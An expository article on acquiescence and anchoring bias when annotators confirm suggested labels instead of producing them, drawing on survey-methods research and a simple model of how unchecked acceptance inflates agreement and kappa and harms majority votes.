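# Acquiescence and anchoring when annotators confirm labels instead of producing them

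## Confirming a label and producing one

Annotation means attaching labels to data. For example, a person reads a chatbot's reply and records whether it is harmful. Developers use thousands of these labels to train an AI system or measure how well one performs. There are two common ways to ask for a label. The annotator may see the reply with the instruction "Rate this reply" and choose between harmful and harmless. Or the annotator may see the same reply with the line "Is this reply harmful? The classifier says yes" and accept or reject the label given by the classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Either way, a label goes into the dataset, and nobody can tell later which method it came from unless someone recorded it.

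In production labelling, the annotator sees an item and chooses or writes its label without seeing a proposed answer. In verification labelling, the annotator also sees a proposed label, called the suggestion, and accepts, rejects or edits it. The suggestion may come from a person, a search engine or a model. People tend to accept a suggested label more often than they would have chosen it unaided. This also affects agreement between annotators, because two people who accept the same suggestion agree with each other even if neither read the item.

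Verification labelling occurs at several stages of building an AI system. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, uses preference data, which record which of two replies is better. If a record looks doubtful, a platform can ask another judge to choose afresh, or show that judge the recorded choice and ask whether it is right. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking labels, treats these as separate actions, Relabel and Inspect, with different costs and different value as evidence. The same choice arises in red-team grading. A red team attacks a model to see whether it will produce harmful output, and a grader then decides whether the attack worked, sometimes with an automatic verdict already on the screen. People who validate a test or an automatic judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) may also read the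 existing answers and mark those that look wrong.

Survey offices faced this problem long before AI developers did. When an office turns written answers into numeric codes, a second coder can check each code while looking at it (dependent verification), or code the answer without seeing the first code so that the two can be compared (independent verification). *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) draws its account of how people handle AI suggestions from survey research on dependent verification. According to that account, people save mental effort where they can and rely on shortcuts. Liking or trusting a source can override their reasoning about it. They also expect a system to be logical, so they assume there was a reason for a wrong code.

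### Yes-saying and anchoring

Acquiescence is the tendency to say yes or agree whatever the content of the question. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, cite more than a hundred studies that found it in surveys and give three explanations, each with some evidence. Some people agree because they are polite and dislike friction. Some take a statement in a questionnaire to be the researcher's own view and defer to the researcher as better informed. Others agree because they stop thinking about the question early, and people who test a claim tend to look for confirmation first. Politeness perhaps matters less when the suggestion comes from a program. Deference could well matter more, because the classifier's opinion is printed above the button and the annotator no longer has to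 guess what anyone believes. This makes the screen a leading question, one whose wording favours one answer.

Stopping early is a case of satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024), a critique written for AI researchers, attributes it to effort, distraction or lack of interest in the survey's purpose. Respondents satisfice more when questions are long, complex or late in a survey, according to *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025), and an annotation shift can easily involve all three. Whether satisficing leads to a yes depends on the design of the form. Yes is easier if annotators must type the correct value after rejecting a label, but if they must write a reason for every "harmful", then "harmless" is easier, whatever the classifier proposed.

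Anchoring is a bias in judgement towards a value or label seen beforehand. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, so participants had no reason to treat the number as information. They then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

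A less famous experiment in the same article is closer to labelling. One group of participants had to produce values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each value so that the odds were 9 to 1 that the truth lay on a given side of it. A separate group saw the median values from these answers and had to state the odds. The tasks are equivalent on paper, so the second group should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. This doesn't clearly show that seeing the values made them worse judges, because the first group's judgments had been too extreme when checked against the facts.

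An order effect is a change in answers caused only by the order in which questions, options or items appear. Respondents may favour the first option on a list (primacy) or the last (recency), and annotators show something similar. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which the shares of texts marked as hate speech and as offensive language changed when the researchers switched the order of the two labels. In verification labelling, the order that matters most is whether annotators judge an item before or after they see the suggested label, because a suggestion cannot anchor a judgement they have already recorded. In a blind-first design, the annotator therefore records a judgement before seeing any suggestion, and may then revise it.

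Acquiescence and anchoring occur together on a verification screen. An annotator who answers yes to "The classifier says harmful. Is this correct?" may have agreed out of habit (acquiescence) or leaned towards "harmful" after seeing the word (anchoring). To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time.

A split-ballot experiment detects acquiescence by reversing the proposition for half the annotators. Saris and colleagues describe the design for opinion surveys, and it applies directly to annotation. Half the annotators, picked at random, say whether they agree that "this reply is harmful", and the other half say whether they agree that "this reply is harmless". Neither group sees a suggested label. Without acquiescence, the share who agree that the replies are harmful equals the share who disagree that they are harmless. Suppose that annotators who think about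 it find 40% of the replies harmful, but that they say yes without thinking on one reply in five. Then 52% of the answers to "harmful" are yes (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), and so are 68% of the answers to "harmless" (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). These add up to 120%, and the 20 points above 100% are the rate of automatic yeses.

Economists who study survey answers use models of this kind. *Models for Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Consumption Data* (van Soest and Hurd, 2004) describes one from 1995, in which Kanninen assumed that respondents say yes with some fixed probability whatever the truth. She estimated that probability at 0.20 in a study of what people would pay to improve wetlands. The reversed statement should avoid the word "not". In an older experiment that Saris and colleagues review, people judging statements about numbers made errors on 35% of those that contained "not" and on 2% of the affirmative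 ones.

To isolate anchoring, the experimenter drops the yes/no question and varies the suggestion. Every annotator rates the reply's harmfulness from 1 to 7, but half see a classifier score of 2 and the rest see a 6. There is no question to say yes to, so a gap between the groups' ratings must come from the score. The experimenter can also separate the two effects by suggesting "harmful" on every screen and asking some annotators whether the label is right and others whether it is wrong. Yes-saying then raises acceptance of the label under the first wording and lowers it under the second, while anchoring favours "harmful" under both.

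Anchoring can shift a numerical estimate without changing the yes/no answer, as van Soest and Hurd explain. A respondent who believes the household spent $1,400 last month and is asked "Was it $2,000 or more?" may raise the estimate to $1,700 and still correctly answer no. In this version of anchoring, the estimate moves towards the figure in the question but never crosses it, so errors in the first yes/no answer must have another cause. Other experiments have found estimates pulled past a high anchor, so this version doesn't account for all anchoring. A label with only two options can't shift partway, so anchoring either flips it or leaves no trace in the data.

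### When accepting is reasonable

Accepting a suggestion can still be sensible. If a classifier is right 95 times in 100 and a tired annotator 80 times, an annotator who accepts every suggestion will produce more accurate labels, and faster, than one who reads every item. Deferring to such a classifier is like deferring to a competent colleague, which is easier to defend than being swayed by a wheel of fortune. Sensible deference is the main rival to bias as an explanation of why annotators agree with suggestions. Neither a high acceptance rate nor ratings that move towards the suggestion can show which explanation is right, because careless and sensible annotators would both produce them.

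The informative items are those with wrong suggestions. To find them, a researcher needs reference labels, which are the labels treated as correct when scoring a model or an annotator. The researcher also needs enough wrong suggestions, and can add planted errors, suggestions already known to be wrong, to measure how often annotators catch them. The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that annotators accept, and the overcorrection rate is the share of right suggestions that they reject. Beck and colleagues calculated both rates in an experiment in which people looked at tables from company reports and saw, above each table, an emissions figure followed by the words "according to the AI. Is this correct?"

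An undercorrection rate alone doesn't establish that the suggestions caused the errors, because annotators might have mislabeled the same items without them. Over-reliance strictly means doing worse with assistance than without it on items where the assistant is wrong, so detecting it requires a comparison group that labels the same items unaided. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the undercorrection they measured resulted from the suggestions.

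Deferring to a classifier can be a sound policy even if it leads to over-reliance. An annotator who defers to a classifier that is right 95% of the time will do badly on the other 5%, but may still be more accurate overall than they would be alone. Whether the over-reliance is acceptable depends on what the labels are for. The more accurate labels are better training data, but they are close to worthless as a check on the classifier, since the check is meant to find the wrong suggestions.

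### Agreement and kappa

Many annotation projects have no reference labels because the annotators' own labels will become the reference. These projects use inter-annotator agreement instead, which measures how often annotators give the same label. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators match, can be high even when they label at random. Suppose 95 of every 100 replies are harmless, and two annotators each mark a random 5% as harmful without reading anything. They agree on about 90.5% of the replies (0.95² + 0.05²).

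Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance, so the two annotators who read nothing score 0. When each annotator uses two labels equally often, Pₑ is 0.5, and a raw agreement of 0.68 gives a kappa of 0.36. Krippendorff's alpha is a related coefficient that allows more than two annotators and missing labels.

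Kappa corrects only for the chance agreement that comes from label frequencies. A shared suggestion leads two annotators to agree item by item, just as careful reading would, and this agreement raises kappa. Beck and colleagues raise this objection to studies that inferred good data quality from agreement between raters, because agreement may overstate quality if the raters saw the same machine-made labels.

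### A model of unexamined acceptance

A simple model shows how large the overstatement can be. Each item has two possible labels, and the suggested label is right with probability s. With probability a, the annotator accepts the suggestion without checking it. Otherwise, the annotator judges the item independently, with accuracy p. The probability a resembles Kanninen's fixed probability of saying yes, except that the automatic answer is the suggested label.

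The annotator's label is right if the annotator accepted a right suggestion or judged correctly:

accuracy = as + (1 − a)p

The same expression can be written p + a(s − p), so suggestions raise accuracy when they are more accurate than the annotator and lower it when they are less accurate.

Agreement between two annotators takes three cases. With probability a² both accept, and then they agree for certain. With probability 2a(1 − a) one accepts while the other judges. They then agree if suggestion and judgement are both right, which has probability sp, or both wrong, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − p), because with only two labels there is only one way to be wrong. With probability (1 − a)² both judge, and they agree if both are right or both are wrong. Altogether:

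agreement = a² + 2a(1 − a)[sp + (1 − s)(1 − p)] + (1 − a)²[p² + (1 − p)²]

Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on their own, suggestions are right 60% of the time, and annotators accept half of the suggestions without checking them (p = 0.8, s = 0.6, a = 0.5). Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Agreement is 0.25 + 0.28 + 0.17 = 0.70, compared with 0.68 for two unaided annotators. If the two classes are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions, kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.40. A project manager who tracked only agreement would conclude that the suggestions had helped a little.

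| With p = 0.8 | No suggestions | Half accepted unexamined, s = 0.6 | Half accepted unexamined, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one annotator | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Raw agreement of two | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Kappa (balanced classes, symmetric errors) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Majority of three correct | 0.896 | 0.724 | 0.848 |
| Items on which all three agree | 52% | 55% | 64% |
| Share of those items that are wrong | 1.5% | 15.8% | 6.9% |

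Suggested labels reduce the accuracy of majority votes most. Projects collect several labels per item because independent annotators make mistakes on different items, so a vote cancels many of them. Suggestions lead annotators to make mistakes on the same items. When the suggestion is right, each annotator is right with probability 0.9, and a majority vote of three is right with probability 0.972. When the suggestion is wrong, those probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.352. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the vote's accuracy is 0.724, compared with 0.896 for three people working without suggestions.

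Projects that want a clean subset often keep only the items on which all annotators agreed. Under this model, that subset grows from 52% to 55% of the data, but its error rate rises from 1.5% to 15.8%.

Scoring the suggesting model against these labels also inflates its measured accuracy. The model is right on 60% of items, but it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 78% against the labels of one annotator who saw its suggestions. It would have scored 56% against an unaided annotator's labels, which is slightly too low because the annotator's own mistakes count against it. Anyone who validates an automatic judge by having people look over its verdicts risks the larger error, which overstates the judge's accuracy.

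With these numbers, each annotator is more likely than not to accept a suggestion when it is wrong. As the panel grows, its majority vote therefore converges on the suggestions, which are right 60% of the time. The majority vote of equally skilled annotators working without suggestions would converge on the correct labels. With suggestions, the vote stops converging on the correct labels when (1 − a)p drops below one half, which for p = 0.8 means that annotators accept more than 37.5% of suggestions without checking them.

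Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated checks. In their model, each Inspect returns pass or fail. The log-odds of a pass are w if the recorded label is right and −w if it is wrong, and a bias the judges share, such as a preference for longer replies, adds d to these log-odds. If d is greater than w, a wrong label passes more often than it fails, and a platform that counts each pass as independent evidence assigns ever more probability to the wrong label. If d is exactly 2w, a wrong label with the bias passes as often as a right label without it, so repeated inspections cannot distinguish the two cases. In either case, someone who initially gave the label a 60% chance of being right and the bias a 50% chance of being present would still give the label a 60% chance after unlimited inspections. A fresh label can distinguish the cases, unless the bias distorts fresh labels in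 the same proportion to their reliability. The theorems assume that the parameters are known, and the bias in the paper's example comes from features of the replies, not from seeing the suggested label. An annotator who accepts labels without looking has much the same effect on the count of passes.

If the suggestions improve to s = 0.8, equal to the annotator's own accuracy, the accuracy of a single label stays at 0.80 and agreement rises to 0.76. The accuracy of a majority vote of three still falls, from 0.896 to 0.848. If annotators accept half the suggestions without checking them, the suggestions would have to be right about 88% of the time before the majority vote gained any accuracy.

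Accepting suggestions unchecked can also lower agreement between annotators. If suggestions are right 60% of the time and annotators accept 20% of them unchecked (a = 0.2), agreement falls from the unaided 0.68 to about 0.65, because an annotator who copies a wrong suggestion usually disagrees with colleagues who judge for themselves. Agreement exceeds 0.68 only when annotators accept more than about 43% of suggestions unchecked. A drop in agreement after a project introduces suggestions therefore doesn't prove that annotators are examining them.

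The model gives every annotator the same a on every item, but Beck and colleagues found that people who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors, and that annotators caught misread digits far more often than errors that required knowledge of the annotation rules. If obvious errors prompt annotators to examine the item, suggestions do less damage than the model predicts, while plausible errors may do more. The model also assumes that unaided annotators make unrelated mistakes. Real annotators make mistakes on the same hard items, so 0.896 overstates the accuracy of an unaided vote, and suggestions probably reduce accuracy by less than the model implies. The model doesn't represent anchoring separately, because it assumes that an annotator who examines an item judges it as if there were no suggestion. It also ignores the benefits of suggestions, which can point out a detail the annotator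 missed or save time that could be used to collect more labels.

Saris and colleagues point out that people may say yes mostly when they have no real opinion, in which case another format would only have made them guess. The same could be true of annotators. On an item where an annotator would otherwise guess and be right half the time, a suggestion that is right 60% of the time is an improvement, and the comparison with p = 0.8 understates its value.

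If the model holds, a researcher can calculate a from the two error rates. Annotators accept a wrong suggestion with probability a + (1 − a)(1 − p) and reject a right one with probability (1 − a)(1 − p), so undercorrection minus overcorrection equals a. In the worked example that is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This calculation requires that the items with wrong suggestions be no harder than the others. Researchers can meet that condition by planting errors, but a classifier's natural errors usually don't meet it. The calculation also gives only the rate at which annotators accept suggestions without looking. Finding out whether they do so from fatigue, a habit of saying yes or justified trust in the classifier requires experiments that vary the question and the suggestion separately.

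## Survey respondents asked whether they agree

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested Americans for acquiescence with a pair of opposite statements about crime. One random group heard that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. Another heard the same sentence with "individuals" and "social conditions" swapped. Agreement with the first statement should have matched disagreement with the second, but 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second (Kalton and Schuman, 1982, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*).

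If everyone gave one answer or the other, 56.8% agreed with the second statement. So most of one group blamed individuals, and most of the other blamed social conditions. The two majorities add up to 116.4%, which means 16.4% said yes automatically if everyone else answered sincerely. The 43.2% who disagreed with the second statement must all be among the 83.6% who answered sincerely, because anyone who said yes automatically would have agreed. About 52% of sincere respondents therefore blamed individuals.

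Researchers can also compare a statement with a forced choice, a question that spells out the alternatives. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, did this with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Half the respondents said whether they agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The other half chose whether men are better suited, women are better suited, or both are equally suited. In 1974, 47.0% of the first group agreed with the statement, while 33.1% of the second chose men. In 1982 the figures were 37.7% and 24.4%.

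| Years of schooling | Agreed with the statement, 1974 | Chose men, 1974 | Agreed with the statement, 1982 | Chose men, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 56.6% | 33.3% | 54.5% | 32.7% |
| 12 | 44.5% | 37.5% | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| 13 or more | 38.7% | 28.1% | 24.3% | 19.9% |

Both question forms show the belief declining by about nine points in eight years, so a researcher interested only in the trend could have used either. But in 1982 the least and most educated groups differed by 30 points when asked whether they agreed with the statement and by 13 points on the forced choice, so much of the apparent difference in opinion came from how people responded to the form of the question.

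The forced choice may overstate acquiescence, because it also introduces the idea of equal suitability to people who might not have thought of it. Kalton and Schuman note that adding a real alternative to a question often changes the answers a lot, while adding only "or oppose" to "Do you favour" changes them little. Reversed statements isolate yes-saying better, but a forced choice better shows what a survey would gain from rewriting the question.

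### Rumours and unreliable panels

Acquiescence matters most for rare beliefs, because automatic yeses can make up much of the agreement with them. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), Hill and Roberts reversed 53 statements about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts in surveys in the United States and China. Some respondents judged whether "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" was true, while others judged a version saying he did not. All but one of the 53 beliefs looked more common when a yes meant holding the belief than when a no did.

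Some of the gaps were large. In one case, 64% of respondents agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% disagreed with the reversed statement. In another, 24% agreed that people sometimes need to be "a little violent" to make sure votes are counted correctly, but only 12% disagreed with the reversed statement.

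Hill and Roberts correct for acquiescence by, in effect, averaging the two versions, which gives 18% for the question about violence. The average is right if yes-saying raises the first figure by as much as it lowers the second. If a fixed share of respondents say yes automatically, this is true only when about half the population holds the belief. The excess agreement on violence is 12 points, so under that model the sincere figure is the reversed version's 12% divided by the 88% who don't say yes automatically, or about 14%. The average is higher because automatic yeses to the original count non-believers as believers, while automatic yeses to the reversal hide only believers, who are far fewer. The same arithmetic applies to annotation when the label is rare, such as "harmful" in a set of mostly harmless replies.

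Many of the reversals contained "not", which some people miss. Suppose that 80% of people hold a belief, and that respondents get 35% of the negated statements wrong, the error rate in the older experiment on statements about numbers. Only 59% would then reject the reversal (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35), even if nobody said yes automatically. Hill and Roberts found 80% and 52% on whether presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, so misreading could account for most of that gap. It can't explain the gap on violence, because misreading the reversal makes a rare belief look more common, and the reversal on violence made the belief look less common.

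The size of the effect also depends on who takes the survey. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, found that the survey vendor had coded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, and that Hill and Roberts had analysed this as a real value. Without those 14 people, acquiescence rose with education instead of falling. Hill and Roberts accepted the correction. It left their main findings intact, but the new result on education contradicted decades of research.

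Cruz and colleagues then repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people on the original online platform, Lucid, and 3,036 people from Bovitz, a panel with more reliable respondents. The average gap between the two versions was 14.7 percentage points in the original data, 11.7 in the new Lucid survey and 4.9 on Bovitz. Each step up the education scale added 2.2 points to the gap in the original data and 1.2 in the new Lucid survey, but made no detectable difference on Bovitz. Cruz and colleagues conclude that the strange result came from inattentive or dishonest respondents, some of whom claimed postgraduate degrees they didn't have.

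Attention checks didn't solve the problem. Among Lucid respondents who passed every check, each step of education still added 0.8 points, though the evidence for this was weak. Carelessness alone doesn't explain a gap, because someone who clicks at random answers "true" as often as "false" to both versions. The careless respondents must therefore have favoured "true". Annotation projects that recruit through online marketplaces could face the same kind of respondent, so an acquiescence rate measured on one workforce could be three times too high for another.

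### Why people agree

The competing explanations predict acquiescence from different people. If the cause is politeness, the same people should agree whatever the subject, and more readily with an interviewer than on a web form. Deference should be strongest among people who feel they have lower status than the researcher. Satisficing, a theory that Jon Krosnick brought to survey research, predicts agreement mainly on hard or boring questions. Uncertainty could affect even careful, educated people, but only on subjects they know little about.

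Acquiescence doesn't depend on politeness towards an interviewer, because it also occurs in web surveys, which have no interviewer. Deference and satisficing would both lead people with less schooling to say yes more often, so education can't distinguish between them. Paying for accuracy is a better test of satisficing, since it should make people think harder. Hill and Roberts found similar acquiescence on questions about political facts with or without payment for correct answers. The payments may have been too small to make people try harder, or trying harder may not have helped.

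The evidence on uncertainty is mixed. People answer questions about subjects they know nothing about. Kalton and Schuman give two examples in which 30% of respondents gave opinions on proposed laws that few, if any, could have heard of. An explicit "no opinion" option cut this to 10% or less. Hill and Roberts found larger gaps in China, where many of the statements concerned American rumours. On the Bovitz panel, Cruz and colleagues found no significant wording effect for the heavily publicised claim that the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed credible reports of people eating pets.

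Other results from Cruz and colleagues are harder to explain by uncertainty. People who scored badly on four questions about politics acquiesced no more than those who scored well. On Bovitz, the gap was largest when respondents could answer "not sure". If people say yes because they don't know, this option should shrink the gap, since they could choose it instead.

Hill and Roberts also found more acquiescence among strong liberals and strong conservatives. In the UC IGCC interview *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, Seth Hill said that he and Roberts didn't fully understand this, because strong partisans should have firmer beliefs than people who ignore politics. Careless respondents might be responsible here too, if they often choose the ends of an ideology scale. Carelessness is the best explanation for the difference between the two panels, but no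 explanation has clear support for the five points that remain on the better panel.

### Asking for the answer directly

Survey researchers can avoid agree/disagree questions. For example, they can ask people to rate their health from excellent to bad, instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. They call such rating questions item-specific or construct-specific, because the answers name what they want to measure.

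Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, tested both formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples across Europe. Everyone answered questions in one format, and random groups answered them again in another format about an hour later. The researchers then used the correlations between answers to estimate two quantities. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions instead of their reaction to the format. If someone's answers to unrelated questions rise and fall together only in the agree/disagree format, the format is probably responsible. Multiplying the two gives the quality of a question:

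quality = reliability × validity

Two survey questions were about whether family doctors treat patients as equals and whether they discuss treatment with patients before deciding. When people were asked how often doctors did these things, the average quality across 14 countries was 0.76 for the first question and 0.74 for the second. When they were asked whether they agreed that doctors "usually" did these things, quality was 0.40 and 0.37, and with "rarely" it was 0.18 and 0.20. Quality is the square of the correlation between a person's answer and their actual opinion, so the correlation was about 0.87 for the "how often" questions and about 0.44 for the "rarely" statements.

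For a third question about doctors, the agree/disagree format did better. Asking how often doctors keep the whole truth from patients had a quality of only 0.21, compared with 0.48 for asking whether respondents agree that doctors "usually" do. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents couldn't know the answer, in which case no format would produce a good judgement.

In a second experiment, people in ten countries described their jobs. Statements with answer options from "not at all true" to "very true" had an average quality between 0.58 and 0.64, while item-specific questions with the same number of options reached 0.80. Belgium was an exception, with about 0.9 for the statements and 0.5 for the item-specific questions. In a later experiment on immigration, item-specific questions with four options again had higher quality than agreement scales with five or seven.

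These results don't prove that acquiescence causes the problems with agree/disagree questions. People who consistently say yes should reduce validity, because their answers depend on the format. Validity fell sharply in the experiment on doctors, which fits acquiescence, though Saris and colleagues accept that other reactions to the format could have caused the drop. In the experiment on jobs, validity was close to 1 for every format, and the whole difference between formats came from random error.

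The extra work of translating an opinion into agreement may explain that error. A respondent must work out what a statement measures, decide where they stand, and then convert that position into a degree of agreement. The conversion is ambiguous because someone may disagree with "I am generally a happy person" if they are unhappy, if they rarely feel much either way, or if they are always happy and find "generally" too weak. Similarly, an annotator who rejects "This reply is mildly harmful" may think the reply is harmless or extremely dangerous.

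*Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) compared the two formats in two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study, using questions about political efficacy, the sense that one can understand and influence politics. Direct, construct-specific questions were no more reliable or valid than agree/disagree questions, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. Saris and colleagues also cite older comparisons, some favoring each format. The European experiments deserve more weight because they cover more topics and countries, but the Belgian results and the American study make it unsafe to assume that a new format will always help.

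### The order and direction of questions

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one even when neither contains a suggestion. In a British experiment that Kalton and Schuman review, interviewers asked about driving standards in general and about standards among younger drivers. When the general question came first, 34% said that standards in general had fallen, compared with 27% when it came second. The whole difference came from people aged 45 or older, among whom it was 12 points.

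Kalton and Schuman suggest that some people who had just criticised young drivers took the general question to be about everyone else. This differs from anchoring, which would draw the second answer towards the first. The order effect may disappear when other questions separate the two. That happened in early results from a similar experiment on abortion, though Kalton and Schuman wanted to replicate the result before relying on it.

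The figures in a question can bias answers, just as loaded words can. Locander and Burton tested this with questions about family income. They asked one group "more than $5,000?" and then raised the figure until people said no. They started another group at $25,000 and lowered the figure until people said yes. Kalton and Schuman report that 37.5% of the first group gave an income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% of the second.

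Constant yes-saying can't explain this difference, because someone who says yes to everything ends up in the highest income group whether the figures rise or fall. Anchoring could explain it, since the first group started from a low figure and the second from a high one. A wish to finish quickly could also explain it. When the figures rose, respondents could finish soonest by saying no, which recorded a low income, and when the figures fell, by saying yes, which recorded a high one. Both explanations predict the direction that Locander and Burton found, so comparing these two groups isn't enough to distinguish them.

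### Showing people last year's answer

Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly, so researchers can suggest each respondent's own previous answer, a practice called dependent interviewing. In the proactive version, respondents see the old answer first and say whether it still holds. In the reactive version, they answer without help, and the interviewer mentions the old answer only if something seems to be missing or to have changed. Survey offices do something similar when one coder checks another's occupation codes, although the suggested code then comes from someone else.

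Without reminders of their earlier answers, panel members can give answers that change greatly from one survey to the next. *A Questionnaire Design for Dependent Interviewing* (Hoogendoorn, 2004) examines a Dutch web survey of household savings. About 7.5% of respondents reported that their mortgage debt had changed by more than half in a year. Roughly one in three checking accounts seemed to disappear between surveys, which financial experts considered unrealistic.

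Hoogendoorn showed returning respondents the assets they had listed the year before. Among people who had reported owning a checking account, the chance of reporting one again rose from 0.91 to 0.98. For deposit accounts it rose from 0.61 to 0.77, and for cars from 0.88 to 0.96. The improvement was larger for individual accounts, with the chance of reporting the same checking account again rising from 0.64 to 0.92.

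Consistency, like agreement between annotators, doesn't establish accuracy, so Hoogendoorn looked for false confirmation in the balances. The share of checking accounts with exactly the same balance as a year earlier rose from 3% to 16%. Hoogendoorn considered 16% low enough to show that the design had limited satisficing, and suggested that some balances recorded as unchanged had changed by a negligible amount.

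However, negligible changes explain little of the rise. The share of accounts whose balance changed by less than 10% or less than 100 guilders, including those with no change, rose from 18% to 28%. About 10 of the 13 extra points therefore replaced larger changes. Some of those larger changes were probably mistakes that the reminder prevented, but others may have been real. The comparison also used different years and had no random control group, so the economy or the composition of the panel could have contributed.

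*Can I Just Check* (Lugtig and Jäckle, 2014) has a stronger test, using a British experiment that linked survey answers to government records of benefit payments. One random group answered without reminders and reported 338 benefits, about 90% of the recorded total of 374. In another group, interviewers asked about any benefit that a person had received in the past but hadn't mentioned this time. That group reported 401 benefits, about 99% of the recorded total of 407.

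The reminder encouraged people to say yes by telling them they had received the benefit before. If many had agreed falsely, the total would probably have exceeded the records, but it was six short. False yeses and forgotten benefits can cancel out in a total, so some answers may still have been wrong, but this is good evidence that the reminders mainly helped people report payments they had really received. The gains mattered most for poor households. In the 2006 wave of a larger British survey, reminders and other check questions together raised estimated income at the fifth percentile by 10%, although estimated poverty rates barely changed.

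In a review of earlier research, *Let Me Tell You What You Told Me*, Ridolfo and Edgar (2015) conclude that false confirmation has been a minor problem in household surveys but a significant one in several surveys of establishments such as farms. In one study of cattle inventories, respondents whose old and new figures didn't match tended to change the old figure instead of working out what had happened to the animals. Householders usually know whether they receive a benefit once someone reminds them, but a farmer may need to search records or redo a calculation, so accepting the easy answer saves the farmer more work.

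Ridolfo and Edgar cite research in which respondents disputed their own previous answers when interviewers used different words, for example "memory impairment" for what the respondent had called dementia. Respondents can therefore overcorrect by rejecting a correct suggestion because of its wording.

Dependent interviewing is a favourable case for suggestions because the respondent's previous answer is usually still correct and reminds them of things people often forget to mention. An annotator judging whether a reply is harmful has the reply on the screen and little to remember, so the success of reminders in panel surveys doesn't show that suggested labels will help.

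### When yes means more questions

People are less inclined to agree when agreeing creates work. Hoogendoorn's original questionnaire asked people which types of asset they owned, then asked for the bank, holder and balance of each account. Returning respondents could expect every yes to bring more questions. Nearly one in ten of those who had reported a checking account the previous year now said they had none. Saying no saved time, and people are unlikely to forget that they have a bank account, though some may have forgotten or misunderstood.

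Survey researchers call it motivated misreporting when respondents learn that a yes leads to follow-up questions and start to say no. To detect it, researchers can randomly split respondents into two groups, asking one group all the yes/no questions before any follow-ups and the other group the follow-ups immediately after each yes. The second group soon learns that a yes brings more questions. If it then says yes less often, the follow-ups are the likely reason, because the yes/no questions are identical.

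A similar decline occurs in long lists. In a British readership survey that Kalton and Schuman describe, reported readership of weekly publications was a quarter lower when they were listed last than when they were listed first. Respondents may have learned to say no, or they may have been tired.

Under Hoogendoorn's redesign, respondents gained little by simply agreeing. Those who accepted last year's list of accounts still had to give each new balance, and they could avoid this only by removing an account. Returning respondents finished the questionnaire only about 10% faster than new ones, so confirming the old answers didn't save them much time.

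Motivated misreporting can also hide acquiescence from the reversed-statement test. Let a be the share of people who say yes automatically and b the share who say no to avoid follow-up questions, whichever statement they hear. The remaining 1 − a − b answer sincerely, and between the two halves of the sample their yeses add up to 1 − a − b. The automatic yeses add a in each half, so the total is:

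2a + (1 − a − b) = 1 + a − b

The excess over 100% is therefore a − b, the difference between the two biases. If 15% of people always say yes and another 15% always say no, the two halves add up to exactly 100%. The test detects no acquiescence, even though 30% of the answers don't depend on the statement.

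## Coders who check another coder's work

Survey researchers can't look up a respondent's true opinion, so they infer acquiescence from reversed statements and similar tests. Occupation coding leaves better evidence, because other coders can reread the original answer years later and decide whether its label was right. For example, someone writes "drive a lorry for a dairy" on a census form, and a coder finds the matching category in a manual and records its number. Statistical offices used this evidence to measure how well people check each other's labels.

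Lyberg (1986) reports in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* that the office hired around 300 temporary coders for each census, and that coding the 1970 census took more than 300 person-years. In codes with several digits, each digit narrowed the category given by the earlier ones, so a wrong first digit could put a factory worker in mining. In 1970, 13.5% of the final occupation codes were wrong. The rate fell to almost 8% in 1975, when there were fewer questions to code and the office had merged categories that coders couldn't tell apart when answers were vague, such as tailors and dressmakers.

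Coding errors in opposite directions partly cancel when an office counts the people in each occupation, but not when researchers follow individuals over time. In an early study of the Swedish labour force survey, only 40% of the apparent moves between broad occupational groups were real, and coding errors had produced the rest.

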